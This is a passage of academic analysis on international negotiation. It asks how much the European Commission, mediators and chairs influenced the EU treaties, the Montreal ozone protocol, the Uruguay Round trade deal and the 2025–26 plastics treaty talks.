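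Each government's enthusiasm for European integration was scored from its parties' manifestos, by subtracting negative statements about integration from positive ones. In late 1984, a proposal needed 45 of the Council's 63 votes. The three least enthusiastic governments, Ireland (0), Greece (0.34) and Denmark (1.72), had 11 votes between them. The other governments could outvote these three, but not if the United Kingdom joined the three with its 10 votes. The United Kingdom, which scored 1.80, was therefore the government whose support would complete a majority, so the Commission had to satisfy it.

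The Commission made about 14 per cent more proposals for each extra point of support from this decisive government, with a margin of error from 4 to 25 per cent. The effect was stronger for changes to existing laws than for new ones. It fell to roughly 8 per cent when Häge and Toshkov allowed for the rush of laws that created the EU's single market around 1990.

This fits the idea that the Commission holds back proposals it expects to fail, but it has other possible explanations. Governments that favour integration may ask the Commission for more laws, for instance, which would produce the same pattern even if the Commission never considered whether its proposals would pass. Häge and Toshkov also used the majority threshold for the whole period, whereas Tsebelis and Garrett argue that national vetoes dominated the Council until 1987.

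The 1984 figures allow a rough estimate of how much selection might reduce the number of proposals under unanimity. The Commission would have needed the support of Ireland, which scored 1.80 points less than the United Kingdom. If the 14 per cent relationship also held for this difference, the Commission would have made about a fifth fewer proposals. It may well not hold, because the 14 per cent figure comes from changes in governments' attitudes over time, not from a comparison of voting rules. A score of 0 may also mean only that a government's parties said little about Europe.

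### Tax proposals and the veto

The Commission does not always wait until success is certain before making a proposal. In 2011, it proposed a common way to calculate the taxable profits of companies that operate in several member states and to divide those profits among the countries. Governments could not agree, and the Commission relaunched the plan in two parts in 2016. It withdrew both in 2023, when it proposed a replacement.

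Yet some tax proposals pass quickly despite the veto. In January 2016, the Commission proposed a directive against tax avoidance by companies, and the Council adopted it unanimously that July. Both this proposal and the earlier one needed unanimity, so that requirement cannot explain why one passed in less than six months while the other failed for twelve years. The anti-avoidance rules set minimum standards and left each country's tax system largely in place, whereas the earlier plan would have changed how countries share the profits they tax, a change from which some governments could expect to lose.

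These cases also show how much a success rate depends on how researchers count proposals. The Commission withdrew and rewrote the common tax plan, so it could count as one twelve-year failure or as several shorter ones. A researcher who measured delay only among adopted laws would leave the plan out and conclude that tax proposals move faster than they do.

Even a careful comparison between tax laws and other laws would not isolate the effect of the veto. Governments have kept unanimity for tax partly because they disagree about tax and regard it as central to national independence, so tax proposals might do worse than others even under majority voting. A better test would follow one subject as it moved from unanimity to majority voting, and compare how many proposals the Commission made before and after the change and what share passed. The results could still mislead if governments gave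 up the veto because their disagreements had already faded.

### After adoption

Adoption figures do not measure whether governments later carry out what they have agreed. The Antarctic records show that this can take a long time. According to the UK government page *The Antarctic Treaty*, a Measure adopted at a treaty meeting takes effect only once all the Consultative Parties entitled to attend that meeting have approved it. Any of these governments can therefore still hold up a Measure that it let pass at the meeting.

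As van Elteren and Kleshnina point out, the meetings adopted Measures on insurance for tourism in 2004, on liability for environmental damage in 2005 and on landings by ship passengers in 2009. None of the three is in force yet, so they do not bind the governments that adopted them. All three would still count as successes if success were measured by adoptions.

Even a treaty in force may have little effect. Van Elteren and Kleshnina cite a review of studies on the impact of treaties, which found that treaties outside trade and finance had mostly failed to produce their intended results.

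## Officials' influence in the European treaty negotiations

Scholars have debated for decades whether governments would have reached the same agreements on the treaties that built the EU, then called the European Community, without the officials who drafted them. Counting adopted texts cannot answer this kind of question. Every member government had to consent to each treaty. The Commission took part in the talks, but it had no vote and lacked the special rights over proposals that it has in ordinary European lawmaking, so its role was much like that of any other drafting body.

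Many scholars still gave officials much of the credit. The most famous of these officials are Jean Monnet, first head of the Commission's predecessor in the 1950s, and Jacques Delors, who became Commission president in 1985. Ernst Haas, who began publishing on the subject in 1958, saw such officials as one of the main forces that kept integration going. In 1989 Wayne Sandholtz and John Zysman, writing mainly about Delors, went further and treated officials' leadership as necessary for integration.

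*A New Statecraft?* (Moravcsik, 1999) challenges this view with a study of five negotiations, one from each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s. Moravcsik objects that earlier studies chose successful talks in which officials had been active, then assumed that the activity caused the success. In a working-paper version, Moravcsik (1998) counts some of his own earlier work among the single-case studies that addressed the wrong puzzle.

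### What officials would have to add

An official without formal power can still propose a workable plan before talks begin, suggest compromises during them, and rally groups inside the member countries behind an agreement. Moravcsik calls these initiation, mediation and mobilisation. His null hypothesis, the assumption he keeps unless the evidence contradicts it, is that governments can do all of this themselves. They employ millions of people and have far more at stake than any official. If they also have enough information and ideas, they will find any deal that benefits them all, and the governments that need the deal least will get the best terms.

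An official's work has no influence if it is redundant, because a government is already doing the same thing, or futile, because the governments will not accept what it promotes. To show that officials mattered, a scholar has to identify something that governments lacked and officials could supply. Moravcsik compares five things that officials might have supplied, each of which would give them influence in different places.

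| Explanation | What governments lack | Where officials should matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Creative leaders | Imaginative proposals | Under the most gifted officials, repeatedly |
| Honest broker | Trust in one another | Disputes over who gains, such as farm prices and monetary union |
| Champion of Europe | Legitimacy in the eyes of the public | Increasingly over time, as belief in Europe grows |
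| Expertise | Technical and legal knowledge | Complex subjects such as farming and money |
| Network manager | Coordination between ministries and with unorganised groups | New subjects that cut across many ministries |

Scholars had mostly relied on the first four, which treat each government as a single decision-maker and look for obstacles between governments. Moravcsik's own proposal, the network manager, places the obstacle inside countries. A government may overlook a good agreement because the firms that would gain from it have not organised, a ministry listens only to opponents, or the subject is split among so many ministries that nobody sees all of it.

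### Four negotiations that governments ran themselves

Between 1955 and 1957, six countries negotiated the Treaty of Rome, which set up the common market. New schemes "sprang up like mushrooms" in the eighteen months before the talks, one foreign minister observed. The main proposals for the common market came from German and Dutch politicians. Monnet at first opposed it because he preferred Euratom, a joint organisation for atomic energy. He secretly urged the German and French leaders, Konrad Adenauer and Guy Mollet, to drop the common market, but Germany would not accept Euratom alone. Adenauer and Mollet struck many of the key compromises directly, with occasional help from the Belgian and Dutch foreign ministers. Monnet also brought socialist politicians and union leaders together across borders, but the critical supporters in each country were business groups, farmers and conservative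 parties.

The farm talks of the 1960s are the clearest example of officials drafting texts without deciding their content. The Commission, under its first president, Walter Hallstein, drafted many of the proposals for the Common Agricultural Policy, and the political scientist Leon Lindberg noted that the final rules differed little from its initial proposals. Moravcsik instead compares the outcome with what the Commission had wanted. It had wanted low support prices, openness to imports and central administration, but the governments chose high prices, protection from imports and decentralised administration. In nearly all the controversial cases, the Commission stayed involved only by reversing its own position.

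Hallstein then overestimated his influence. In 1965 he tried to link the farm agreement to centralised financing, and the French president, Charles de Gaulle, responded with a six-month boycott. The boycott ended with governments gaining an informal right to veto decisions that touched their vital interests, and Hallstein lost his post. Moravcsik argues that if Hallstein's earlier successes had come from unusual political skill, he should have kept succeeding.

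In the late 1970s the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, and the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, launched the European Monetary System to stabilise exchange rates. The Commission president, Roy Jenkins, had given speeches in favour of monetary integration, but he later estimated that he had contributed less than a quarter of the Franco-German proposals. His one distinctive idea, large transfers from richer to poorer countries, got no serious consideration. Rallying support at home would probably have done harm, because Schmidt faced opposition from the German central bank and Giscard from his coalition partners. The two negotiated in secret and avoided the Community's usual channels. They also supplied the European symbolism themselves, with a ceremony at Charlemagne's throne in Aachen.

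Officials seem to have had less influence on the Maastricht Treaty of 1991, which set the timetable for a single currency, than Delors's role suggests. In 1988 and 1989 he chaired the committee of central bank presidents whose report was the treaty's blueprint for monetary union. An associate claimed that Delors had written every phrase of the report, but when Moravcsik interviewed members of the committee, including Delors, none could recall a significant proposal that Delors had originated or blocked. Most of the report's provisions came from a plan some twenty years old. The German and French leaders had also fixed the committee's mandate in advance in a way that favoured monetary union.

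During the treaty talks, Delors sided with France and Italy against German demands, including an autonomous central bank and explicit economic conditions for joining. Germany won on nearly all these points. Delors also helped organise a Dutch draft for a completely new treaty, which almost all the other governments refused to discuss. Moravcsik credits him with some influence on secondary matters, such as the legal form of social policy and funding for poorer members.

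These findings count against most of the explanations in the table. Farm prices and monetary union were complex issues that divided governments, so an expert or an honest broker should have had influence there. But the governments had their own experts and often saw the Commission as a participant with an agenda.

### The exception

The Single European Act, negotiated in 1985 and in force from 1987, introduced majority voting for most of the laws needed to remove trade barriers other than tariffs, such as differing product standards and customs paperwork. It accompanied a Commission White Paper, a policy document with nearly 300 proposals for a single market. Delors and his commissioner for the internal market, Arthur Cockfield, are the officials most often credited with the Act.

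Many governments already wanted a similar agreement. European firms were losing ground to foreign competitors, multinational investment was growing, and Britain had proposed market reforms. But Britain's proposals had not won wide support, and no government had put forward a detailed plan close to the final agreement before the Commission and the European Parliament did. Moravcsik finds that this happened in only this one of the five negotiations.

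He traces the gap to the way governments divide their work. The White Paper covered food-safety rules, industrial standards, financial services, indirect taxes and customs checks. National ministries saw almost nothing in common among these subjects. Foreign ministers found the details too technical, and the technical officials had little authority to negotiate. One insider could not recall any national minister attending a Council meeting on such matters before the reform began. The Commission was small enough to consider the subjects together and had no ministry's clients to protect.

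Few of Cockfield's proposals were new. He found most of them in "the desk drawers of Commission officials", as one official recalled. The Commission had launched a programme against technical trade barriers in 1969, which led to more than a hundred directives, and Cockfield's predecessor, Karl-Heinz Narjes, had been developing a wider programme since 1981. Officials therefore contributed more by combining old solutions into a package that national leaders could recognise and support than by inventing a new one.

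The evidence that officials also organised business support is weaker. In the early 1980s a commissioner encouraged multinational firms to form the European Roundtable of Industrialists, and members of the European Parliament set up a group that rallied large companies against trade barriers. Yet immediately after the White Paper appeared, the Roundtable discouraged the Commission from pursuing it. The Roundtable did not become an influential supporter until shortly after governments had agreed. Of the domestic obstacles Moravcsik describes, the division of the subject among ministries best fits this sequence.

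Governments, rather than the officials, chose what to agree on. Before taking office, Delors toured the capitals and found wide support for the internal market but not for the monetary, institutional or defence reforms he preferred. Once talks began, national leaders and their representatives made the main bargains, with help from the governments holding the presidency. Moravcsik concludes that officials helped the governments achieve a shared gain but did not change how they divided it.

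He also questions the importance of the Cassis de Dijon ruling, which Garrett and Weingast had described as a focal point. By the 1980s, two decades of attempts to write common product rules had failed, so accepting one another's goods was the only workable form of liberalisation left. On this view, the ruling may have led the Commission to act a few years earlier, but it did not single out one of several good solutions.

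### Would governments have stepped in?

Moravcsik examines many proposals within each negotiation, some successful and some not, so his evidence is broader than five outcomes. But all five negotiations ended in agreement, so his study cannot show how often talks fail for lack of a mediator. An official's absence might matter most in talks that fail.

Moravcsik argues that the governments left no significant gains unrealised. His evidence is that participants did not complain of missed opportunities, later commentators identified none, and governments had considered many alternatives. These checks would detect a beneficial agreement that somebody proposed and the others mishandled, but would probably miss one that nobody thought of. By Moravcsik's own account, that was the danger with the single market package, whose parts were scattered across national ministries.

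*Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam* (Pollack 1999) also sets a demanding standard for influence, requiring a proposal to be "both unique and successful". An official who advances a plan that a government has also advanced gets no credit. This rightly excludes officials who attach themselves to a winning idea. But it also excludes an official who persuades governments to concentrate on one of ten plans they have already circulated, even though the choice of that plan may be the official's work.

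Governments may also leave a task undone because an official is doing it. If Delors had not drafted the central bankers' report, one of the bankers could have, since they had the expertise. It is harder to know whether the others would have accepted a colleague's text as readily. The strongest evidence against the officials' influence comes from cases in which governments rejected what the officials wanted, as with farm prices and the German demands at Maastricht. Nobody has to guess what would have happened without the officials in those cases, at least as far as their distinctive aims are concerned.

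### Deadlock between governments

Oran Young, a leading scholar of international negotiation, replied the same year in *Comment on Andrew Moravcsik, “A New Statecraft?”* (Young 1999), calling the study "powerfully argued and provocative". His main objection, as Moravcsik quotes it, is that governments tie themselves down with threats, promises and other tactics meant to improve their own share, and that skilful leaders can free them from these positions. Young points to the long nuclear arms talks and rounds of trade negotiations, and to failures over climate change and the law of the sea.

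In *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation*, Moravcsik (1999) replies that he had already tested Young's argument under the heading of the honest broker. If Young were right about Europe, governments would have misjudged one another's aims, failed to produce their own compromises and trusted officials more than each other. Officials would also have mattered more where the conflict over gains was sharpest. Moravcsik found none of these patterns in the negotiations.

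He attributes slow talks to domestic politics. Governments did not remove the trade barriers until economic pressure grew in the 1980s, and the Maastricht talks had to fit the German chancellor's electoral calculations. East–West arms talks moved quickly once Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet aims. In such cases a mediator would have been able to do little until domestic politics changed.

This answers Young's use of delay as evidence, since a long negotiation does not prove that the governments needed a better mediator, or that they didn't. Two governments can understand each other fully and still be stuck because each has publicly promised not to move first. An official's text could then let both accept the same compromise at once. In the five European negotiations, governments usually found such compromises themselves, so Young's objection barely weakens those findings. It does limit how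 far they apply to other negotiations, and Moravcsik concedes that agreements may be harder to find in talks with more participants, less capable governments or looser rules.

### The chair who hears both sides

Moravcsik asked, as one of his theoretical objections, why a government would tell a mediator what it hides from its rivals. Jonas Tallberg (2002) answers this more directly in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, arguing that a trusted chair can pass on information selectively.

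An official who learns both sides' real limits can propose a deal that both will accept, as in the monitoring station example in the first section. Confiding in a chair is also safer than confiding in an opponent, because a government that admits its limit to the other side may have to give way without getting anything in return. A chair can propose the compromise without revealing who was prepared to move.

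In Tallberg's theory, governments create chairs to deal with predictable problems in negotiations. Without a chair, competing proposals may fill the agenda, the group may have no one to speak for it to outsiders, and governments may miss deals because they hide how far they would compromise. A chair who handles these problems comes to know the subject, the procedure and the other participants' aims better than most of them do.

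A chair can also use these advantages for private ends, and Tallberg expects the rules of appointment to affect how often this happens. A chair who hopes for re-election has reason to serve the group. When the position rotates, governments may tolerate some favouritism because each will get a turn. A permanent chair has the most freedom to be selfish, other things being equal. Close supervision can restrain a chair, but a chair who must reveal everything cannot keep the confidences that make a compromise possible. Under unanimity, the chair's main task is to find any agreement that every government will accept, rather than steer the group towards the one the chair prefers.

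The 2002 paper sets out this theory without testing it, so it does not overturn Moravcsik's findings about the Commission, but it does suggest another way to read them. In the Maastricht negotiations, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands held the presidency in turn and mediated where necessary, with the help of fewer than a dozen officials from the Council's secretariat. Moravcsik counts this as governments managing for themselves, but it fits equally well with the idea that governments needed a broker and the presidency already filled that role.

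A government that holds the presidency keeps its own vote, so it is not strictly a body that drafts without deciding. The secretariat officials who assisted the presidency had no vote, but Moravcsik does not measure their contribution separately. His evidence therefore supports the claim that the Commission was redundant better than the claim that governments could have managed without any officials.

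### How much governments already know

Pollack accepts most of Moravcsik's findings and asks when they should hold. He argues that officials without formal powers can shape an agreement when governments are unsure of the facts or of their own aims and the officials are better informed. Governments were in this position in the mid-1980s, when they had many possible reforms to choose from. By Maastricht they no longer were, and the Commission's earlier success had made them harder to influence. One of Delors's staff said that the Commission had once been able to count on "being ahead of other people strategically", but that governments now examined all the implications of its proposals.

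Pollack adds a sixth negotiation, the 1996–97 conference that produced the Treaty of Amsterdam. Governments had years of notice and knew roughly what they wanted. The Commission had learned from Maastricht and proposed only what it thought governments might accept. The treaty's provisions on employment, social policy and justice resemble the Commission's opinion of February 1996, but Pollack thinks the Commission was probably following the governments on these subjects. It did not get what it wanted on other subjects, including majority voting and the number of commissioners.

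Pollack accepts that officials may have had some influence that was harder to see. Most of the Amsterdam talks used papers that the presidency had prepared with the Council's secretariat and, to a lesser extent, the Commission. A senior Commission official told him that the Commission had helped behind the scenes to shape the rules on asylum and visas and to protect its own right to propose laws. Pollack reserves final judgement until there is more research, including interviews with officials from the governments and the EU's institutions.

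He also explains how officials gain room to act after governments have given them powers. Governments can watch them, cut their budgets or overrule them, but monitoring takes time and sanctions need votes. Suppose ten of fifteen governments dislike an official's decision and five approve of it. The ten can overturn it if ten votes are enough, but the five can protect it if all fifteen must agree. Governments must agree unanimously to change a treaty to take powers away from officials, and at Amsterdam Britain tried and failed to reduce the powers of the Court of Justice.

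Governments that foresee this difficulty add restrictions at the start. When the Amsterdam treaty brought immigration and asylum into the Community's main legal framework, it made the Commission share the right of proposal with the member states for the first five years. During that time the Council also had to decide unanimously, so the Commission had almost no control over the outcome.

Pollack warns that governments are strongest and officials weakest at treaty conferences, so judging officials by these conferences alone would introduce serious selection bias. This narrows Moravcsik's conclusion without refuting it, because Moravcsik chose the conferences for officials' weakness there, to isolate influence that did not come from formal powers. For a drafting body that never gains such powers, the conferences are a better comparison than the Commission's daily work.

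The member states are less typical of governments in international negotiations. The Community had between six and twelve members during these negotiations, all with capable administrations and long experience of dealing with one another. Moravcsik points out that officials elsewhere might have either less influence or more. The Commission had about 15,000 staff and more prestige than most secretariats, so if even its leaders rarely mattered, officials elsewhere might matter less. But governments that meet constantly and understand one another's politics also need less help. A small ministry facing nearly 200 other delegations may have no source for a workable compromise except the secretariat.

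## Officials' drafts in the ozone, trade and plastics talks

Moravcsik's complaint that scholars mostly study successful talks could also be made about two famous negotiations outside Europe, one on the 1987 ozone treaty and the other on the world trade agreement of the early 1990s. In both, governments adopted much of a text issued by an official without a vote. In August 2025, however, governments negotiating a treaty against plastic pollution rejected two texts from the chair.

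### Tolba's text on the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Governments signed a convention on protecting the ozone layer in Vienna in 1985, but it did not limit CFCs. Talks on a protocol that would limit the gases began in December 1986.

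The United States wanted to eliminate nearly all emissions in steps. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, names the European Community (EC) as the main opponent and says Japan and the Soviet Union also opposed controls. Benedick was the chief US negotiator, so this is one side's account. After two sessions governments had still not agreed on any cuts, although the Austrian chair, Winfried Lang, had drafted an article that combined a freeze, later reductions and regular reviews.

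Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian scientist, headed the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which organised the talks. He had not taken part in the first two sessions in person. The US government urged him in February 1987 to play an active role, according to *Ozone Protection Negotiations*, a State Department memo (Negroponte, 1987).

Before the third session, UNEP brought together scientists who had predicted different rates of ozone loss and had them run their models on the same nine scenarios. Most differences between the models were smaller than each model's own margin of error. Tolba told governments that they could no longer use scientific disagreement as a reason to oppose limits. Japan, which UNEP had not invited, wanted its own expert to check the results.

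At that session, held in Geneva in April, Tolba first asked for an end to production by 2000. He then met the heads of a few delegations and wrote a more modest text. The table shows the figures in UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), its *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) and the text adopted in Montreal on 16 September, which appears in UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987). Periods in years run from the day the protocol takes effect.

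| Limit on CFCs | Tolba's opening demand, April | Tolba's text, April | Draft, July | Protocol, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 1986 levels | 1990 | Within 2 years | Within 1 year | From July 1989 |
| First cut | 20% by 1992 | 20% within 4 years | 20% within 4 years | 20% from July 1993 |
| Later cuts | 20% more every two years, to zero by 2000 | 30% more within 6 or 8 years | 50% in total within 8 or 10 years | 50% in total from July 1998 |

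Tolba's April text offered two versions of the second cut. In one, it would take place after six years if a majority of the members voted for it. In the other, it would take place after eight years unless two-thirds voted against it. Suppose 16 of 30 members oppose the cut. Under the first version they could stop it, but under the second they would need 20 votes. The second version thus makes the cut the default if governments cannot agree on anything else.

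The protocol uses this second version and makes the cut even harder to cancel. The two-thirds who vote against it must also account for at least two-thirds of the members' consumption.

No delegation formally accepted the April text. Canada, the Nordic countries, Switzerland and New Zealand thought it might be too weak, while the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union thought it might be too strong. But Negroponte reported general agreement that the final protocol would probably look much like it. Tolba asked for written comments by June and held another round of private talks in Brussels. A group of lawyers then worked out the structure of the July draft. According to a footnote, though, Tolba inserted every figure in the article on cuts.

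### How much was Tolba's own work?

Governments had already suggested most of the main numbers. In its opening statement at Geneva, before Tolba wrote his text, the EC offered a freeze followed by an automatic 20 per cent cut. Switzerland proposed a 50 per cent cut within five years. The United States had long argued for a freeze, scheduled reductions and regular scientific reviews. By Pollack's standard, which also requires a successful proposal to be unique, Tolba gets little credit for the size of the cuts. He also failed to get the complete phase-out he had asked for.

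Tolba did combine these proposals into a single schedule that the EC and the United States could both present at home. The EC wanted to postpone any decision on cuts beyond the first 20 per cent, and his text included a second cut in the treaty but allowed governments to cancel it. A government could have proposed the same thing, but its rivals might have trusted it less.

American leadership probably mattered more than the drafting. The Foreign Service Journal (2010), a magazine for American diplomats, lists American leadership among the critical factors. The United States, like some Nordic countries, had banned CFCs in most spray cans early on, and it appointed a chief negotiator more than a year before the Montreal conference. But the US government was divided in May 1987. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a firm schedule, which the Interior Department and the White House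 budget office were expected to resist. Negroponte warned that moving far from Tolba's text would be politically damaging, because the American press had praised it as a tentative accord. So the text may have helped keep the US government to its own policy.

On another question, governments reached a compromise without Tolba. The EC wanted to limit only the production of CFCs, while the United States wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Robert Reinstein, the American who negotiated this article, explains the difference in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections. He says Europe exported about 40 per cent of what it made. If it produced 100 units and used 60, it could meet a 40 per cent cut in production by ending its exports, leaving its customers abroad short. A limit on consumption would make it reduce its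 own use.

Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission agreed over dinner to limit both. Neither could propose this, because each had instructions to hold firm, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it. Reinstein and his friend then called the idea interesting and promised to take it home. This fits Young's argument that governments can be stuck even when they would accept the same compromise. But here a delegate from another government made the proposal, so the two sides did not need an international official.

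Industry influenced both sides. Benedick says EC policy was based largely on data from a few chemical companies, and recalls an official EC instruction drafted on one company's letterhead. The American company DuPont was already developing substitutes, while Reinstein says its British rival ICI had none yet. Strict limits therefore threatened some producers more than others. Tolba could not change that difference, but it helps explain why the American government could support cuts despite pressure from industry.

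### Making it costly to stay out

A country that stayed out of the protocol would still benefit from the ozone that others protected. It could also keep making cheap refrigerators with CFCs and sell them to countries whose manufacturers had switched to more expensive substitutes. The protocol addressed both problems by restricting trade with non-members.

Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. They were then to list products containing CFCs and ban imports of those too, unless they objected to the list. They also had to study whether to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as electronics. Governments themselves wanted these measures. At the Geneva session, the United States had said that staying out of the protocol should be unprofitable, and the EC had proposed an import ban.

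An invented example shows how such a ban can work. Ten countries trade with one another, and trade between any two is worth 1 to each. Complying with a treaty leaves a country 3 worse off, after counting the benefit it gets from its own cuts. Countries in the treaty stop all trade with those outside it.

If *k* of the other nine countries have joined, a country that stays out loses trade worth *k*. A country that joins loses 3 by complying and trade worth 9 − *k* with the remaining outsiders, a total of 12 − *k*. Joining is better when *k* is greater than 12 − *k*, which means more than six others have joined.

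| Others that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 |

Without the ban, every country would gain by staying out, whatever the others did. The ban turns this free-rider problem into an assurance problem, in which a country does better by joining if enough others join. Barrett and Dannenberg call that number of countries the tipping point. A treaty can deal with the risk that too few join by taking effect only once enough have. If it required eight in this example, each member would lose 5 by staying in and 7 by leaving. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986.

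The method would fail if complying cost 12 instead of 3, because a country would then stay out even when all nine others had joined. Members that ban trade with outsiders also lose trade themselves, and the outsiders may retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg find that when retaliation is possible, linking trade to a shared benefit can at best create a coordination problem, in which everyone may still stay out.

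The evidence on the ozone treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members is encouraging. Barrett and Dannenberg cite research by Wagner which found that, because of these restrictions, countries that joined early led others to join. Reinstein says members never had to impose them, since everyone joined in the end. A non-member could also keep its trade by showing that it had made the same cuts, and he recalls only Colombia using this exemption.

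His recollections are not always accurate. He says that South Korea was one of the countries the restrictions were meant to persuade to join, and that it was absent from Montreal, but the final act lists it among the 55 participating states.

### Paying poorer countries to join

Trade restrictions were a weaker threat to large developing countries that expected to make CFCs for their own markets. The protocol therefore gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person. The July draft had suggested a limit of 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms and a delay of five or ten years. Benedick recalls an Indian diplomat's view: "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." But the 1987 text only promised to "facilitate" aid and did not set up a fund.

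China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol at first, and wanted help paying for new technology. In 1990 Tolba again held informal talks. UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting* mentions these talks together with progress on financing. That June, governments meeting in London agreed to create a fund for developing countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund and the trade restrictions both encouraged countries to join, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

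In London, governments also replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, the date Tolba had asked for in 1987. New evidence was probably the main reason. A scientific panel had reported in March 1988 that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, which the earlier models had not predicted. Cheaper substitutes also made a phase-out easier to accept.

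Governments had made such changes easier by giving up part of their veto. If members cannot reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, as long as those in favour account for at least half of the members' consumption of those chemicals. The decision then binds all members. According to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the adjustments agreed in Copenhagen in 1992 became binding on all members in September 1993. The treaty's later success is therefore only partly evidence of what drafting can achieve when every government has a veto.

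After the ozone treaty was adopted, its list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than 90. ADST cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level between 2050 and 2070.

### Dunkel's package on world trade

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) set the main rules for world trade before the WTO replaced it in 1995. In September 1986 its members began the Uruguay Round, which covered subjects including farm goods, services, patents and the settlement of disputes. Farming was the hardest subject to agree on. Meunier's *What Single Voice?* reports that the United States and the EC were each spending about $25 billion a year on farm support. In 1987 the United States proposed to end all farm subsidies by 2000, but the EC would only reduce them. Because of this dispute, the Brussels meeting that was supposed to conclude the round in December 1990 failed.

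Arthur Dunkel, the Swiss head of the GATT, issued a complete draft agreement on 20 December 1991. Much of it recorded what negotiators had already settled. Where they had not agreed, Dunkel and the officials chairing the working groups chose the wording themselves. Governments were to accept or reject the results as a whole.

The EC objected to the farm section. Meunier argues that its negotiators could offer little because any member could, in practice, hold the common position close to existing policy. France, the largest farm exporter in Europe, wanted to keep its export subsidies. Dunkel told the EC to settle the matter with the United States first. Meunier writes that Dunkel "ordered" this, but Dunkel had no power to make either side agree.

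The EC and the United States took almost a year to reach a deal. In May 1992 the EC reformed its farm policy, partly to avoid a budget crisis, which gave its negotiators more room to compromise. When the talks stalled again that autumn, the United States threatened 200 per cent tariffs on $300 million of European food. The two sides agreed in November at Blair House, the US president's guest house in Washington.

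Dunkel's draft had called for a 24 per cent cut in the volume of subsidised farm exports over six years. The Blair House deal reduced this to 21 per cent and kept the draft's 36 per cent cut in spending on those subsidies. It also protected farm programmes from legal challenges if they followed the agreed terms. The two sides were bargaining over changes to the draft instead of starting again from their 1987 positions.

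Even then the deal nearly collapsed. France accused the Commission of exceeding its instructions and tried to restore the national veto. After its government changed in March 1993, France accepted the part on oilseeds but vowed to oppose the rest. The United States and the EC reopened the deal, and France got better terms. The EC then approved the whole agreement unanimously to satisfy France, although a majority could in theory have approved the parts on trade in goods, including farm products.

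Most of the sections outside farming survived, for several likely reasons. Many had already been through years of negotiation. A government that reopened one section also invited others to reopen the parts it valued. France had a stake in the package because it had accepted farm talks in 1985 only in exchange for talks on services, which it exported on a large scale. The worst dispute was mainly between two parties, so the rest of the text could wait while they settled it.

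Like the ozone restrictions, the trade agreement gave reluctant governments a reason to join, though it did not punish outsiders in the same way. Its members moved their commitments from the old GATT to the new WTO, so a country that refused the package risked losing its guaranteed access to the largest markets.

Dunkel's contribution is hard to separate from the governments'. He could not settle the farm dispute, in which both sides had a great deal at stake and one side's members could hardly agree among themselves. The governments could have assembled the other sections themselves after Blair House, but his text saved them the work.

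### Two rejected texts on plastics

In March 2022, the UN Environment Assembly called for a legally binding agreement on plastic pollution. According to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*, the agreement was to cover the full life cycle of plastic, including production, design and disposal. Many governments wanted to limit how much plastic the world makes, while oil-producing states wanted the treaty to concentrate on waste and recycling. Plastic is made from oil and gas, so a limit on production would reduce what these states can sell. A session in Busan in late 2024 ended without agreement.

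The chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, tried to break the deadlock in Geneva in August 2025. On 13 August, a day before the session was due to end, he issued a text that set no limits on production. Many governments that wanted such limits rejected it outright, and some oil producers complained that it went beyond what they could accept. In the early hours of 15 August he issued a second version, which acknowledged that current levels of production and consumption were unsustainable but still set no limits. Governments would not accept this as a basis for negotiation either, and went home without an agreement.

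The chair moved towards the least willing governments, as the voting models predict, but the more ambitious ones had vetoes too. Once a weak treaty is in place, the oil producers could block any attempt to strengthen it. Governments that expect this may prefer to keep negotiating, even if a weak treaty might seem better than none. Some may also have refused in the hope of a better text.

Vayas Valdivieso later resigned. When governments met in Geneva on 7 February 2026 to replace him, they could not agree on a successor and held a vote. Julio Cordano of Chile defeated candidates from Senegal and Pakistan in the second round, according to Eurocom's *Чилийски дипломат поема преговорите за глобален договор срещу пластмасовото замърсяване* (2026), a Bulgarian report based on an AFP story. Governments were choosing between three people, not voting on limits, so the result is weak evidence for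 a campaigner's claim to AFP that few states opposed a treaty.

The vote did show that these governments can decide something without consensus. The committee's draft rules would allow a two-thirds vote on the treaty itself as a last resort, but some governments reject this rule. Cordano has not threatened to use it. In The New Indian Express interview *Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*, he said he believed governments could adopt an ambitious treaty by consensus.

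Cordano has worked differently from his predecessor. He held informal talks with the heads of delegations in Nairobi in the summer of 2026, and in August issued a text he called an "Aid to Negotiations". Informal talks may help governments explore compromises, but Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry* reports that observers who want a strong treaty complained of being excluded.

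A lawyer at the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also objected that the word "production" had been removed or put in brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed. Cordano replied in Packaging Insights' *UN Global Plastics Treaty* that such decisions belonged to the member states. CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reports that delegations discussed the text in Bangkok in late September and that Cordano said in October that a deal was possible in March 2027.

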